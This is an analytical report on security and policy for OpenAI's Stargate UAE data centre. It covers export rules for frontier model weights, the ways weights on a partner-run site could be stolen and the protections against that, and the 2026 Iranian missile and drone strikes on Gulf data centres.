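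Speed is a weaker reason for local inference than the launch statement implies. An extra 0.2 seconds is hardly noticeable when an answer takes several seconds, let alone when a model works on a task for an hour. It would be noticeable in spoken conversation, where people usually reply within a fraction of a second, but OpenAI excludes GPT-Live, which appears to be a voice product, from its UAE inference service.

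Data rules are a better reason to run models in the UAE. Emirati requirements to keep data in the country are spreading in government, health care and finance, according to tbreak. A hospital under such a requirement cannot send patient records to Texas, so OpenAI has to run a model in the UAE to serve it. But the hospital may not need a frontier model, because last year's may be good enough for summarising records.

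Idle chips would be expensive. Epoch AI expects the first 200 megawatts to cost $7.6 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, it would cost about $4.2 million a day, before electricity. Leaving half of it idle would waste about $2.1 million a day, though G42 or Oracle might bear some of that loss.

But OpenAI could use the data centres' full capacity without running its newest models there. Many ChatGPT requests are simple enough for a smaller model, and OpenAI could send them to Abu Dhabi from other countries too. That would free chips in the United States for the newest models. OpenAI would lose some revenue from Emirati customers who wanted both the best model and local processing, but they are probably a small part of its business.

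OpenAI could go further and run only open-weight models there. It already publishes two, called gpt-oss. Customers have been able to run them on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi since June 2026, according to Oracle's *OpenAI gpt-oss Models Available on B200 Dedicated AI Clusters in Abu Dhabi* (2026). A thief would gain nothing by copying those weights. But customers could buy access to the same models from other companies, so OpenAI would struggle to justify a gigawatt of capacity on that business alone.

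Keeping the UAE one generation behind therefore looks like a sensible compromise, and it resembles what OpenAI was doing in late 2026. It protects OpenAI's lead over competitors, because by the time a model reaches Abu Dhabi, better ones exist elsewhere. It gives less protection against misuse, because a model that can help with cyberattacks can still do so after its successor is released.

### Should the newest weights have to stay in the United States?

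The main argument for a legal requirement is that OpenAI would suffer only part of the harm from a theft. It would lose sales and some of its lead, but if the thief were a foreign government, the United States could lose a military advantage. People who had never used ChatGPT might be victims of cyberattacks that the stolen model made easier. A company that weighs only its own losses will accept more risk than the public should want it to.

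If Google or xAI offered its newest model on Emirati chips, OpenAI would be under competitive pressure to do the same, even if it thought the site was not ready. A common rule would let all the companies wait without losing customers to each other.

Spies target American data centres too, so what matters is how much risk storing weights in Abu Dhabi would add. If OpenAI already keeps its newest weights at many American sites and protects the Emirati site equally well, the increase could be small. However, a foreign government has power over the Emirati site, so weights there would be at greater risk even with the same security measures.

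American companies would also lose business under a ban. Customers who must keep their data in their own country might turn to Chinese open-weight models, which they can run wherever they choose. This argument is weaker if the ban covers only the newest models, because OpenAI could still offer its older ones, which may well be good enough to compete.

A rule requiring the newest weights to stay in the United States would also affect allies. OpenAI offers local inference in Europe, and it would have to withdraw its newest models from there or persuade BIS to exempt friendly countries. The 2025 rule exempted such countries, which was reasonable but required BIS to decide which ones qualified.

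BIS would also need a good definition of an advanced model. The 10^26 threshold is easy to state, but a developer can use a large model to train a smaller one that is nearly as good, with far less computing. Tests of what a model can do would be more relevant, although developers and regulators could argue over the results for months.

Licensing the export of model weights might also raise constitutional problems. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. That concern seems most serious for developers who want to publish their weights. OpenAI would find it harder to argue that copying secret weights to a data centre in Abu Dhabi is a form of expression.

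A permanent ban would be hard to justify, because every model eventually falls behind. A better rule would keep each new model off a foreign site until the site had passed an independent security inspection or comparable weights were freely available. The 2025 rule contained versions of both conditions. BIS could revive them for the UAE alone by adding them to the approved-entity list. BIS could check fairly easily which models OpenAI offers there, since OpenAI tells its customers. To detect an unreleased model, it would need access to the site's records.

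## How weights on a partner-run site could be stolen, and what protects them

OpenAI may keep valuable weights at Stargate UAE to serve customers whose data must stay in the country. Khazna built the halls, G42 may own some of the chips, and Emirati staff will probably guard the doors. A thief would need only one copy of the weights, but would have to reach it, get it off the site and be able to decrypt it.

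### Ways to reach a copy

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to a military takeover of the building. Attackers had already used the great majority of them against real organisations. Some methods are no easier in Abu Dhabi than in Texas, but others depend heavily on where the building is.

Breaking in over a network is about as hard in either place, because a hacker in Beijing would face much the same OpenAI software at both. An intruder exploits a software flaw or a stolen password, works towards a machine that can read the weights, and sends them out. The weights can leave through the main network, which carries users' questions and answers, or through the separate one that engineers use to manage servers, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI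 Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. At home, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and IAPS notes that the company chose not to tell the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

Administrators already have the access that a hacker would need to gain. They install software and move files between machines, so a bribed or blackmailed administrator could copy weights with few obstacles. This risk also exists at any data centre. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter series, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which a contractor's access let outsiders reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Using a model is a much smaller breach than copying its weights, but the case illustrates how a developer's security depends on its contractors. In Abu Dhabi, the risk depends on who gets administrator accounts. Oracle's engineers could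 do much of the work from the United States, in which case the site's location would matter little. If G42's staff also have accounts, OpenAI is relying on G42 to hire trustworthy people.

Technicians are a greater worry abroad, because staff in the United States can't replace broken parts remotely. If 5 per cent of the first 100,000 chips fail each year, technicians will make about 14 replacements a day, each with a legitimate reason to open a server. Shah and Feldman (2026) point out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that short-term local contractors often do such work, and that someone with regular access could plant a device or fit an altered part. The equipment can be cheap, and RAND mentions a $180 cable that gives its owner full remote control of a computer.

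Shah and Feldman think tampering is possible anywhere but much easier overseas, away from American oversight. If OpenAI suspected a technician in Texas, it could call the FBI, but in Abu Dhabi it would have to call the Emirati authorities, and the country's national security adviser also controls G42. That would be a problem if the suspect worked for G42, and a bigger one if the suspect worked for the Emirati state.

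OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is not a safe baseline for comparison, though. OpenAI depends on partners there as well, including Crusoe, which developed the buildings. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that data centres inside the United States are becoming more valuable targets for physical attacks.

Someone could also alter equipment before it arrives. Servers for the two sites probably come from the same factories, so a change made there would endanger both. Equipment shipped to Abu Dhabi also passes through freight handlers and a foreign customs service, and may spend weeks in storage. Cables, pumps and power units need checking as well as chips. IAPS considers components made in China especially risky, but American data centres also contain them.

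Separate computers run a data centre's cooling, power and door locks. An intruder who controlled them could shut the site down, and could also reach the servers if the two systems shared a network. Khazna probably runs these systems at Stargate UAE, so OpenAI may have little say over them. If Khazna keeps them properly separate from the servers, they are more useful for sabotage than for stealing weights. Official advice on the subject is still incomplete. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a US government draft, covers the computing equipment and leaves building systems, supply chains and staff to a companion project.

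Running chips also give off faint radio signals and draw varying amounts of power. Someone with an instrument nearby can sometimes measure these to infer secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS judges that today's AI chips are probably poorly defended against this, and their secret designs make them hard for outsiders to test. Data-centre standards rarely require enough shielding except for classified work, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank. A hostile tenant in the next rack would be well placed to take such measurements. If OpenAI has the first two buildings to itself, there will be no other tenants, but technicians will still work near the chips.

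Discarded hardware is the last of the main routes for stealing weights. *AI Data Centers*, a trade article, warns that badly discarded drives can expose their data. An AI chip's memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but a storage drive keeps its data for years, and one drive can hold a whole trillion-weight model. The remedy in both countries is to encrypt the drives and destroy them on site. In Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would need its own witness to the destruction or would have to rely on its partner's assurance that it was done.

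### RAND's five security levels

RAND also sorted defences into five levels, according to the attackers they should stop. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login and access logs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, with managed encryption keys |
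| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, and sweeps for hidden devices |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in their ordinary operations | Confidential computing and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network and supervised access for everyone |

RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about the first two. They disagreed much more about the top of the scale. Some thought level 3 measures would stop anybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

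Only level 5 is meant to stop a determined state that can get its people into the building. Level 4 might be enough if the state treated the theft as routine work, but stealing a frontier model could easily be a top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for level 5, is designed for an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

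Even level 5 does not fully protect against the host state. RAND mostly assumed that the thief was a foreign government working in secret. It warned that weights would be significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations on their own soil. RAND's assumption covers a Chinese agent among the technicians in Abu Dhabi, but not Emirati officers at the front gate, whom the guards would probably let in.

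In 2024 RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that engineers could build an inference site at that level with proven technology, but the site would have few outside connections, fixed software and tight limits on physical access. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would be a poor fit for a commercial site like Stargate UAE, which has to serve users across a region and take new models every few months.

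Companies may also need government help to reach level 5. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that private firms cannot provide the necessary counter-intelligence and isolated facilities alone. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme to reach that level. American agencies could provide this help directly in Texas. In Abu Dhabi they would need permission from the Emirati government, which is one of the parties they would be watching.

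OpenAI as a whole appears to be well below level 5. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below level 3. All three articles rely on the same Financial Times story, so they do not corroborate each other. Any such rating also involves judgement, and RAND's formal standard for level 3 was recent enough to be on the programme of a July 2026 workshop, according to the agenda from NIST (2026), the US standards agency.

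If the reported rating is right, Chinese state hackers may already be able to steal OpenAI's weights from the United States, so a copy in Abu Dhabi would add fairly little to their chances. That doesn't justify relaxing security there, because the added risk would grow as OpenAI improved security at its American sites. If those sites reached level 4 and the Emirati one stayed at level 3, the weights would be easier to steal from Abu Dhabi.

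### Encryption, confidential computing and keys

Encryption scrambles the weights so that only someone with the right key can read them. Encrypting them at rest, on storage drives, makes a stolen or discarded drive useless to a thief. Encrypting them in transit protects them from anyone who taps the cable between the United States and Abu Dhabi, or between two racks. Both measures are routine, and both fail if the thief gets the key. Neither protects the weights while the model is running, because a chip has to decrypt weights before it can calculate with them. On an ordinary server, an administrator with enough privileges could then read them from memory.

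Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which the rest of the machine cannot read, even when someone has administrator access. Nvidia promotes the feature as a way to shield models from system administrators, among others. This is very useful where a partner's staff may have accounts on the servers.

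On current Nvidia systems, the AI chip cannot provide this protection alone. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell chips, including the GB300, rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose weights on the AI chips. OpenAI would also need to be sure that the Grace processor in GB300 servers supports the necessary protection. A paper from Anthropic and a security company describes both this kind of design, in which the main processor extends its protection to the AI chip, and a simpler one in which the AI chip has built-in support. VentureBeat reported that Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, extends encryption across the whole rack.

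Researchers have reported that physical access to a server can weaken confidential computing, and chipmakers have generally replied that they did not design it to stop physical attacks. This is a serious limitation at Stargate UAE, where OpenAI would be giving its partner physical access. Confidential computing should be a strong defence against a curious administrator, but it would be much weaker against an intelligence service that could take a server to a laboratory.

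OpenAI would also want to know that a distant machine really was running in this protected mode. Remote attestation provides the evidence, in four steps:

1. As the server starts, its hardware computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
2. The hardware signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. OpenAI checks the signature, and compares the fingerprint with those of software it has approved.
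4. If both are correct, OpenAI sends the key that decrypts the weights, in a form that only this machine can open.

A counterfeit chip or a server with altered software would fail the check and never receive the key. Irregular, the security company that worked with Anthropic, describes attestation as a way to confirm that the software does not copy or leak confidential data. That is true only if the approved software is sound. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker might combine several approved operations to get data out, and that current systems have no mechanism to prevent this. Attestation also assumes that nobody has extracted a chip's secret key, since a thief who had it could imitate the chip. OpenAI also has to run the checks itself, because if G42 ran them and reported the results, OpenAI would have to trust G42.

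Attestation lets OpenAI hold the master keys in the United States and release them to one server at a time. Someone who stole a rack and plugged it in elsewhere would have encrypted weights and no key. OpenAI could also stop supplying keys if it lost confidence in the site. But while a model is running, its key and readable weights are in Abu Dhabi, and withholding further keys would not protect them.

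Holding the keys abroad also makes restarts depend on the cables to the United States. If the cables failed, servers already running could continue, but any that restarted would stay off until the connection returned. OpenAI could avoid this by keeping a spare key server in Abu Dhabi, but that would give thieves a new target there. Occasional outages seem the better choice for a chatbot, though a hospital or ministry that depended on the service might prefer the spare server.

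### What a limit on outgoing data can do

Weights are much larger than most secrets, so nobody can memorise them, and sending them over a network takes time. An operator can lengthen that time by installing hardware that caps how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. The cap has to be in hardware because an intruder who controls a server can change its software.

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table gives the times for other limits and for a model ten times larger.

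| Limit on outgoing data | 1 terabyte | 10 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 93 days |

At 1 gigabit a second, a thief could finish copying the weights overnight, before anyone had investigated an alert, whereas a limit of 10 megabits a second on outgoing data would give the security team more than a week to notice. The limit therefore works only if somebody is watching and can cut the connection. The model's ordinary output must also fit within it.

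Text is compact enough to make this feasible for a single rack. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, and each token is about four bytes of text, a rack of 72 chips would send out about 2.3 megabits a second, well within a limit of 10 megabits a second. Images, speech and video would need a higher limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's hidden reasoning before its answers leave the protected area, which would reduce the traffic further.

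A 10-megabit limit on the entire site would make the service useless, because the first 100,000 chips would together send out about 3.2 gigabits a second. OpenAI could limit each rack separately instead. But a thief who controlled 100 racks could send a different hundredth of the file from each, which would bring the time back down to 2.2 hours. The limit would still help, because taking over 100 racks unnoticed is much harder than taking over one.

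Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and damaging to business. The calculation suggests that each side could be right about a different kind of site. A small protected cluster can have a very tight limit, but a large one that serves the public needs a looser limit and has to rely more on noticing unusual traffic.

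Limiting network traffic, even to zero, doesn't stop someone from walking out with the hardware. A terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so encryption and guards have to protect against physical theft. Network limits also don't protect the research methods that training would bring to the site. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give some of them away.

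### Two-person rules, tamper detection and remote erasure

A two-person rule stops one bribed or careless employee from acting alone. Thiergart and colleagues would require at least two authorised people in the most sensitive areas at all times, and would have everyone else, including suppliers, escorted continuously. With about 14 chip replacements a day, this would be expensive but manageable.

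The two-person rule depends on the two people not colluding or answering to the same authority. Two Khazna employees have the same boss and live under the same government, so pairing them would give little protection against the company or the government. The rule would be much stronger if OpenAI or Oracle employed one person in each pair. A digital version is easier to run remotely. The system could block anyone from copying or exporting weights until two people had approved, and one of them could be in San Francisco.

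Tamper detection ranges from numbered seals to sensors that respond when someone opens a server. It should reveal a technician's hidden device, or a server altered on the way from the factory. It works only if an honest inspector examines the seals and someone acts on the alarms. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design for sites where the parties do not trust each other. The design requires guards and inspections, and does not rely on seals or built-in keys alone. At Stargate UAE, the guards who answered an alarm would probably work for the partner. They would also get used to false alarms if every routine repair set one off.

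If OpenAI loses control of a site, it could try to erase the weights remotely. This can be fast, because deleting the small encryption key makes the encrypted copy on the drive unreadable, without any need to wipe terabytes of weights. But it works only if the machine receives the command and carries it out, and a careful thief would disconnect the machine first. It would be better for servers to erase their own keys if they detect tampering or lose contact for too long, though any false alarm or broken cable might then shut down part of the service. Neither method can erase a copy that has already been taken from the site.

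None of these measures is enough alone. RAND's benchmark calls for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. The layers also have to be independent in practice. If one G42 manager can edit the logs, assign the escorts and authorise repairs, all three defences depend on that manager being trustworthy.

### What is known about Stargate UAE

The partners have announced some of these protections in outline. Cisco will provide network security, and Oracle and OpenAI will be the operators. G42 has described staff screening, access logs and planned chip tracking, and OpenAI has promised to approve all access to its models. In these announcements, the partners do not say who will hold the encryption keys, whether the servers will use confidential computing, or whether hardware will limit outgoing data.

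AI in Arabia's *Stargate UAE Just Added an Air-Gapped Security Layer* gives a much more detailed but unconfirmed account. It reports that the UAE Cybersecurity Council announced new protections on 22 April 2026, after a threat from Iran. These supposedly include attestation for every AI chip, a signed record of each server's history from factory to rack, and an "air-gapped" training zone with no internet connection. Some details fit poorly with what the partners have said. For example, the article refers to H200 servers, but the partners have named only GB300s.

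If the account is accurate, the signed records would make it harder to slip an altered server into the building. According to AI in Arabia, G42 and Cisco keep those records, so OpenAI would still want to check the machines itself. The air gap would protect less than the headline suggests, because it would cover models in training, and the partners promised inference in their launch statement. A model that answers the public needs some outside connection, and according to the article, commercial inference is in a separate public zone. The weights OpenAI is most likely to keep in Abu Dhabi would therefore be outside the air gap.

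OpenAI knows what stronger protection would involve. The draft level 5 standard thanks its head of security, Dane Stuckey, though this does not mean he agrees with it. The standard focuses on measures that take years to plan, such as shielded rooms without windows, double-door entrances and AI chips with better built-in protection. Khazna has already finished the first two buildings, so adding any missing construction features would be slow and expensive. OpenAI can still choose how to manage keys, accounts and escorts before it installs a valuable model.

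OpenAI has more room to negotiate over the later buildings, especially before Khazna pours the concrete. These buildings are unlikely to be complete before mid-2028, which leaves time to specify the walls and entrances, and perhaps to choose a newer generation of chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that the partners should settle such questions before their investments become too costly to reverse.

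## Missile and drone attack on Gulf data centres

Locks, guards and encryption don't protect a data centre from missiles. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. By the next afternoon Iran had hit an American data centre in the UAE.

### The strikes of March 2026

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides its UAE data centres into three physically separate availability zones, so a fire in one should leave the other two working. AWS (2026) recorded in its public fault log that "objects" struck a data centre in one zone at about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March and started a fire. The fire service shut off the mains power and the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn them back on. The Next Web (2026) reports that the attack happened before dawn,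 which is correct in Seattle time but not in UAE time.

AWS advised customers to use the other two zones, but one of those also lost power about 17 hours after the first alert. Some customers who followed the advice would have moved into the zone that failed next. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the strikes as simultaneous, despite the delay recorded in the log.

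AWS designed its main storage service to survive the loss of one zone. When two failed, customers often could not save or fetch files, and they could not start new machines anywhere in the region. AWS then confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE sites directly and that another had landed close to a site in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting.

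The outages disrupted banks, payment companies and ride-hailing apps across the Gulf, according to The Next Web. The Stack reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app also went down, though the bank blamed a regional IT disruption and did not name AWS.

AWS's estimates of the recovery time in the UAE grew steadily longer:

| Date in 2026 | AWS's estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours, for the first zone |
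| 2 March | At least a day, for both damaged zones |
| 30 April | Several months, for the region |
| 15 September | Never, for data and resources held only in the first zone. No date for the rest |

The September notice also lists the third zone as affected, although it had worked normally in early March. AWS did not explain why. In mid-November its log still showed the UAE disruption as unresolved.

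Bahrain fared worse. Drone activity disrupted its AWS region again in late March (The Nation Thailand, *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. MongoDB, a database company that runs its service on AWS, told customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that they could neither move their Bahrain databases to another region nor restore them from backups.

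In July a ceasefire collapsed and Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's central site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to CNBC's *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). CNBC could not verify Iran's claim at the time. CFi.CN's *卫星图像显示亚马逊巴林数据中心遭伊朗导弹重创* (2026) reports that satellite images later showed damage at two sites and that the conflict monitor ACLED counted four attacks between 18 and 24 July. In September AWS told customers that it could not recover any data they had stored only in Bahrain.

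Most customers were running again elsewhere by then. AWS had urged them from the second day to restore their systems from remote backups, ideally in Europe. Customers were responsible for making those backups, so a company that had relied only on copies across the three zones could lose all its data.

Analysts had warned about such attacks. Marks's *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* points to an earlier Washington Post article by Sam Winter-Levy and Chris Chivvis on the danger from drones. But AWS had designed its physical security mainly to keep out intruders, according to AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf states. The same is true of most commercial data centres.

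### The threat to Stargate UAE

Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the March strikes and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). They later named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets". The list included G42, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, four of the six partners in Stargate UAE, according to *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (w.media, 2026).

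On 3 April a Guards general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, threatened the campus itself in a video that showed a satellite image of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight", as quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026). The threat was to retaliate if the United States attacked Iran's power plants, according to DataCentreNews UK's *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (2026). A ceasefire followed within days, and there has been no public report of a hit on the campus.

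The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has targeted it during the war. Its air defences may also cover the campus, but missiles aimed at the base or debris from interceptions could hit the data centre.

Reuters described the location as "not publicly known", but Epoch AI had identified the first two buildings in a satellite image from November 2025, five months before the video. A building site covering several square kilometres of desert is very hard to hide, so secrecy was unlikely to protect it.

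### From one campus to several sites

Reuters reported on 11 September 2026, citing six unnamed people, that Emirati officials began to review the plans soon after the first attacks. The original design put all 5 gigawatts on one campus of 26 square kilometres. Four of the six people now expected a network of data centres across the country.

Officials were also considering building some of the data centres underground, and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Three of the sources described air defences for the new design, including interceptors and drone-jamming equipment. Another expected blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

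G42 replied that work on the campus was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review. This doesn't contradict the Reuters report, because a company can build one phase on schedule while it revises its plans for the next. The first phase, by which Reuters means the whole gigawatt of Stargate UAE, was likely to continue at the original site with some protection against air attack. Reuters could not establish how close the officials were to a final plan, or how it would affect the cost.

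The planned measures protect against different kinds of damage. Thick concrete can protect chips from a small drone, but the transformers and most of the cooling equipment usually stand outside or on the roof. A GB300 rack produces so much heat that it has to shut down within minutes if the coolant stops flowing. In the first AWS zone, the fire service had to cut power to the whole facility to fight the fire. Backup power and cooling would do as much as concrete to keep the service running, provided they are far enough from the main equipment that one explosion can't destroy both.

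Building underground has the same limitation. A hall inside a mountain would be very hard to destroy, but it would still need power lines, cables and a way to release its heat outside. The UAE's mountains are in the north and north-east, in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. These emirates are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so warning times would be shorter.

Dispersal protects against a single large attack and the loss of a shared substation, but it works less well against an enemy with enough drones to attack every site. AWS had already spread its UAE region across separate sites, but Iran knocked out two of the three zones within a day. The whole country is also within range of Iranian missiles.

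Several small sites are also more expensive to guard than one large one. A square campus of 26 square kilometres has a perimeter of about 20 kilometres. Five square sites with the same total area would have a combined perimeter of about 46 kilometres. Each site would need its own guards, substation, cooling plant and spare parts, and perhaps its own interceptors. American inspectors would also have to visit all five sites to count the chips.

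### Moving the work elsewhere

Inference is fairly easy to move between data centres because each request runs independently on a small group of chips, perhaps eight for a model with a trillion weights. If a building in Abu Dhabi failed, OpenAI could send new requests to any other site with a copy of the model. Users would lose the answers in progress and wait slightly longer for the next ones.

The other sites would need spare chips, though. Suppose OpenAI had ten equal sites, each 85 per cent busy. If one failed, the other nine would have to run at 94 per cent, which is just about possible. If all ten were already 95 per cent busy, losing one would force some users to wait or use a smaller model. Justin Copie, who heads an Amazon partner company, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce inference capacity is.

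Customers whose data must stay in the UAE are harder to help. Unless the Emirati authorities waived the rule, OpenAI could not lawfully move a hospital's records to Frankfurt after an attack on the Abu Dhabi site. An attack that disabled the site would therefore leave these customers without service. The two finished buildings offer them little security because both are on the same campus. Dispersal would help them much more, by providing a second site elsewhere in the country.

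The chips in a training run exchange updates to the model's weights every few seconds, so if a group of them fails, the rest have to stop. The developer must then restart from the last checkpoint, on another cluster if the damaged one can't be repaired quickly.

OpenAI could easily save the completed part of a training run by copying it abroad. A link of 400 gigabits a second can carry the 12-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model in four minutes. If OpenAI sent a copy to Texas every hour, a strike would destroy little more than an hour's progress. But to finish the run at the same speed, OpenAI would need another cluster of about the same size, and its large clusters in the United States would probably be busy. With half as many chips, the rest of the run would take about twice as long.

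Sending checkpoints to remote storage also conflicts with limiting outgoing data, which is one of the defences against theft. Each checkpoint would take about 27 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit a second, and 111 days at 10 megabits a second. OpenAI could build a separate, faster link only for encrypted checkpoints, but a thief could try to use it to send out stolen data. Inference does not create this conflict, because OpenAI sends a copy of the weights into the country and keeps the original in the United States.

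Dispersal would make training harder even in peacetime, because the sites would have to exchange updates to the model's weights. At two bytes per weight, one exchange for a trillion-weight model is 2 terabytes. A single 400-gigabit-per-second link between two sites would take 40 seconds to carry it, and the chips would be mostly idle during that time. A hundred such links would cut the delay to 0.4 seconds, so training across several Emirati sites is possible but expensive. Developers can also exchange updates less often, at some risk to the model's quality. If the partners use Stargate UAE only for the inference they announced, dispersal will hardly affect performance.

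### Chips and weights after a strike

On 1 March the fire service decided when AWS could restore power. The same would probably happen after an attack on Stargate UAE, where firefighters, soldiers and repair crews would enter without the escorts and two-person checks that might normally apply. Cameras, electronic locks and tamper sensors would stop working once their batteries ran out. OpenAI and Oracle might also evacuate their engineers for their safety, leaving mostly people who work for G42 or the Emirati state.

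The weights would be fairly safe if OpenAI had encrypted the drives and kept the keys in the United States. OpenAI should not count on remote erasure, because the strike may have cut the connection. The main danger would be a spare key server in Abu Dhabi, since anyone who took both it and the drives might be able to read the weights.

Chips are harder to account for after a fire. One of the two finished buildings could hold about 50,000, and the owner would have to work out which had burned, which had water damage and which still worked. If someone falsely recorded 5 per cent of them as destroyed, 2,500 working chips could be removed with the rubble. They would be worth tens of millions of dollars and fill about 35 racks. An independent inspector could check serial numbers in the wreckage, but might have to wait weeks until the building was safe to enter.

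Moving as many as 1,400 heavy racks out before an attack would be slow, and few other places could power and cool them. Sending them to Saudi Arabia would count as a re-export and might need an American licence. Leaving them switched off in a locked, guarded building is probably better than moving them by lorry during a war.

### Who pays for the risk

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so the owners of a Gulf data centre would need separate cover. The price would show how likely insurers think an attack is. The partners in Stargate UAE have not published their insurance terms or said who would bear the loss if a missile destroyed the machines.

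Epoch AI estimates the cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion. On a rough calculation, if the chance of total loss were 1 per cent a year, an insurer would have to charge at least $76 million a year to break even. The owner could afford this, because equipment that lasts five years already costs about $1.5 billion a year. If the chance were 5 per cent, the premium would be at least $380 million a year and would add a quarter to that annual cost.

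It is hard to know which figure is closer, but 1 per cent looks optimistic while the conflict continues. AWS opened its UAE region in 2022 and has permanently lost the data in one of its three zones. That is one loss in about 12 zone-years, or 8 per cent a year. This rate is a poor forecast because it is based on one war, and Stargate UAE may have better defences than AWS had.

Companies' behaviour is better evidence than the missing insurance terms, though it is mixed. AWS absorbed some of the cost by waiving its UAE customers' fees for the whole of March. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi campus by mid-September and described the deal as apparently stalled. Without a lease, OpenAI can wait to see how the war develops while G42 and its backers carry the risk.

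The war may not have caused the delay. OpenAI had also scaled back Stargate projects in countries far from Iran, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus is also reportedly no longer called Stargate. OpenAI told Bloomberg it was making good progress in the UAE.

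### Is a defended site acceptable?

Mohammed Soliman, of the Middle East Institute in Washington, thinks the strikes failed. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that Iran wanted to make people hesitate about the UAE's AI plans, and that commentators were wrong to declare those plans finished. *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (Soliman, 2026) also disputes the idea that AI work should move out of the Gulf to safer places.

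Much of what happened afterwards supports this view. Khazna reported no slowdown in customer demand or confidence, according to Al-Eqtisadiah, and finished the first two buildings. Amazon, whose sites Iran had bombed, announced plans for up to 50 megawatts of AI capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2028. The US government loosened its export controls for the UAE after the war began. Governments and companies in the Gulf have also protected oil and gas plants from Iran for years without closing them.

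An adviser to data-centre operators in the region told Bloomberg that some international investors were carrying on much as before while others preferred to wait. Winston Ma, an AI investor who teaches at New York University, warned that the projects could become high-tech property "without servers" unless Western cloud companies made long-term commitments. Ma expects those companies to spread their data centres around the world as a hedge.

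Military protection may also make the site a more attractive target. The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* reports that a defence-technology executive advised companies to coordinate with the armed forces. It also reports that Iran cited the US military's use of AI on Amazon's platform to justify its attacks on Amazon in Bahrain. If the Emirati armed forces ran their own systems on the campus, Iran would have a stronger argument for attacking it. Separate military sites, such as those proposed inside mountains, would weaken that argument.

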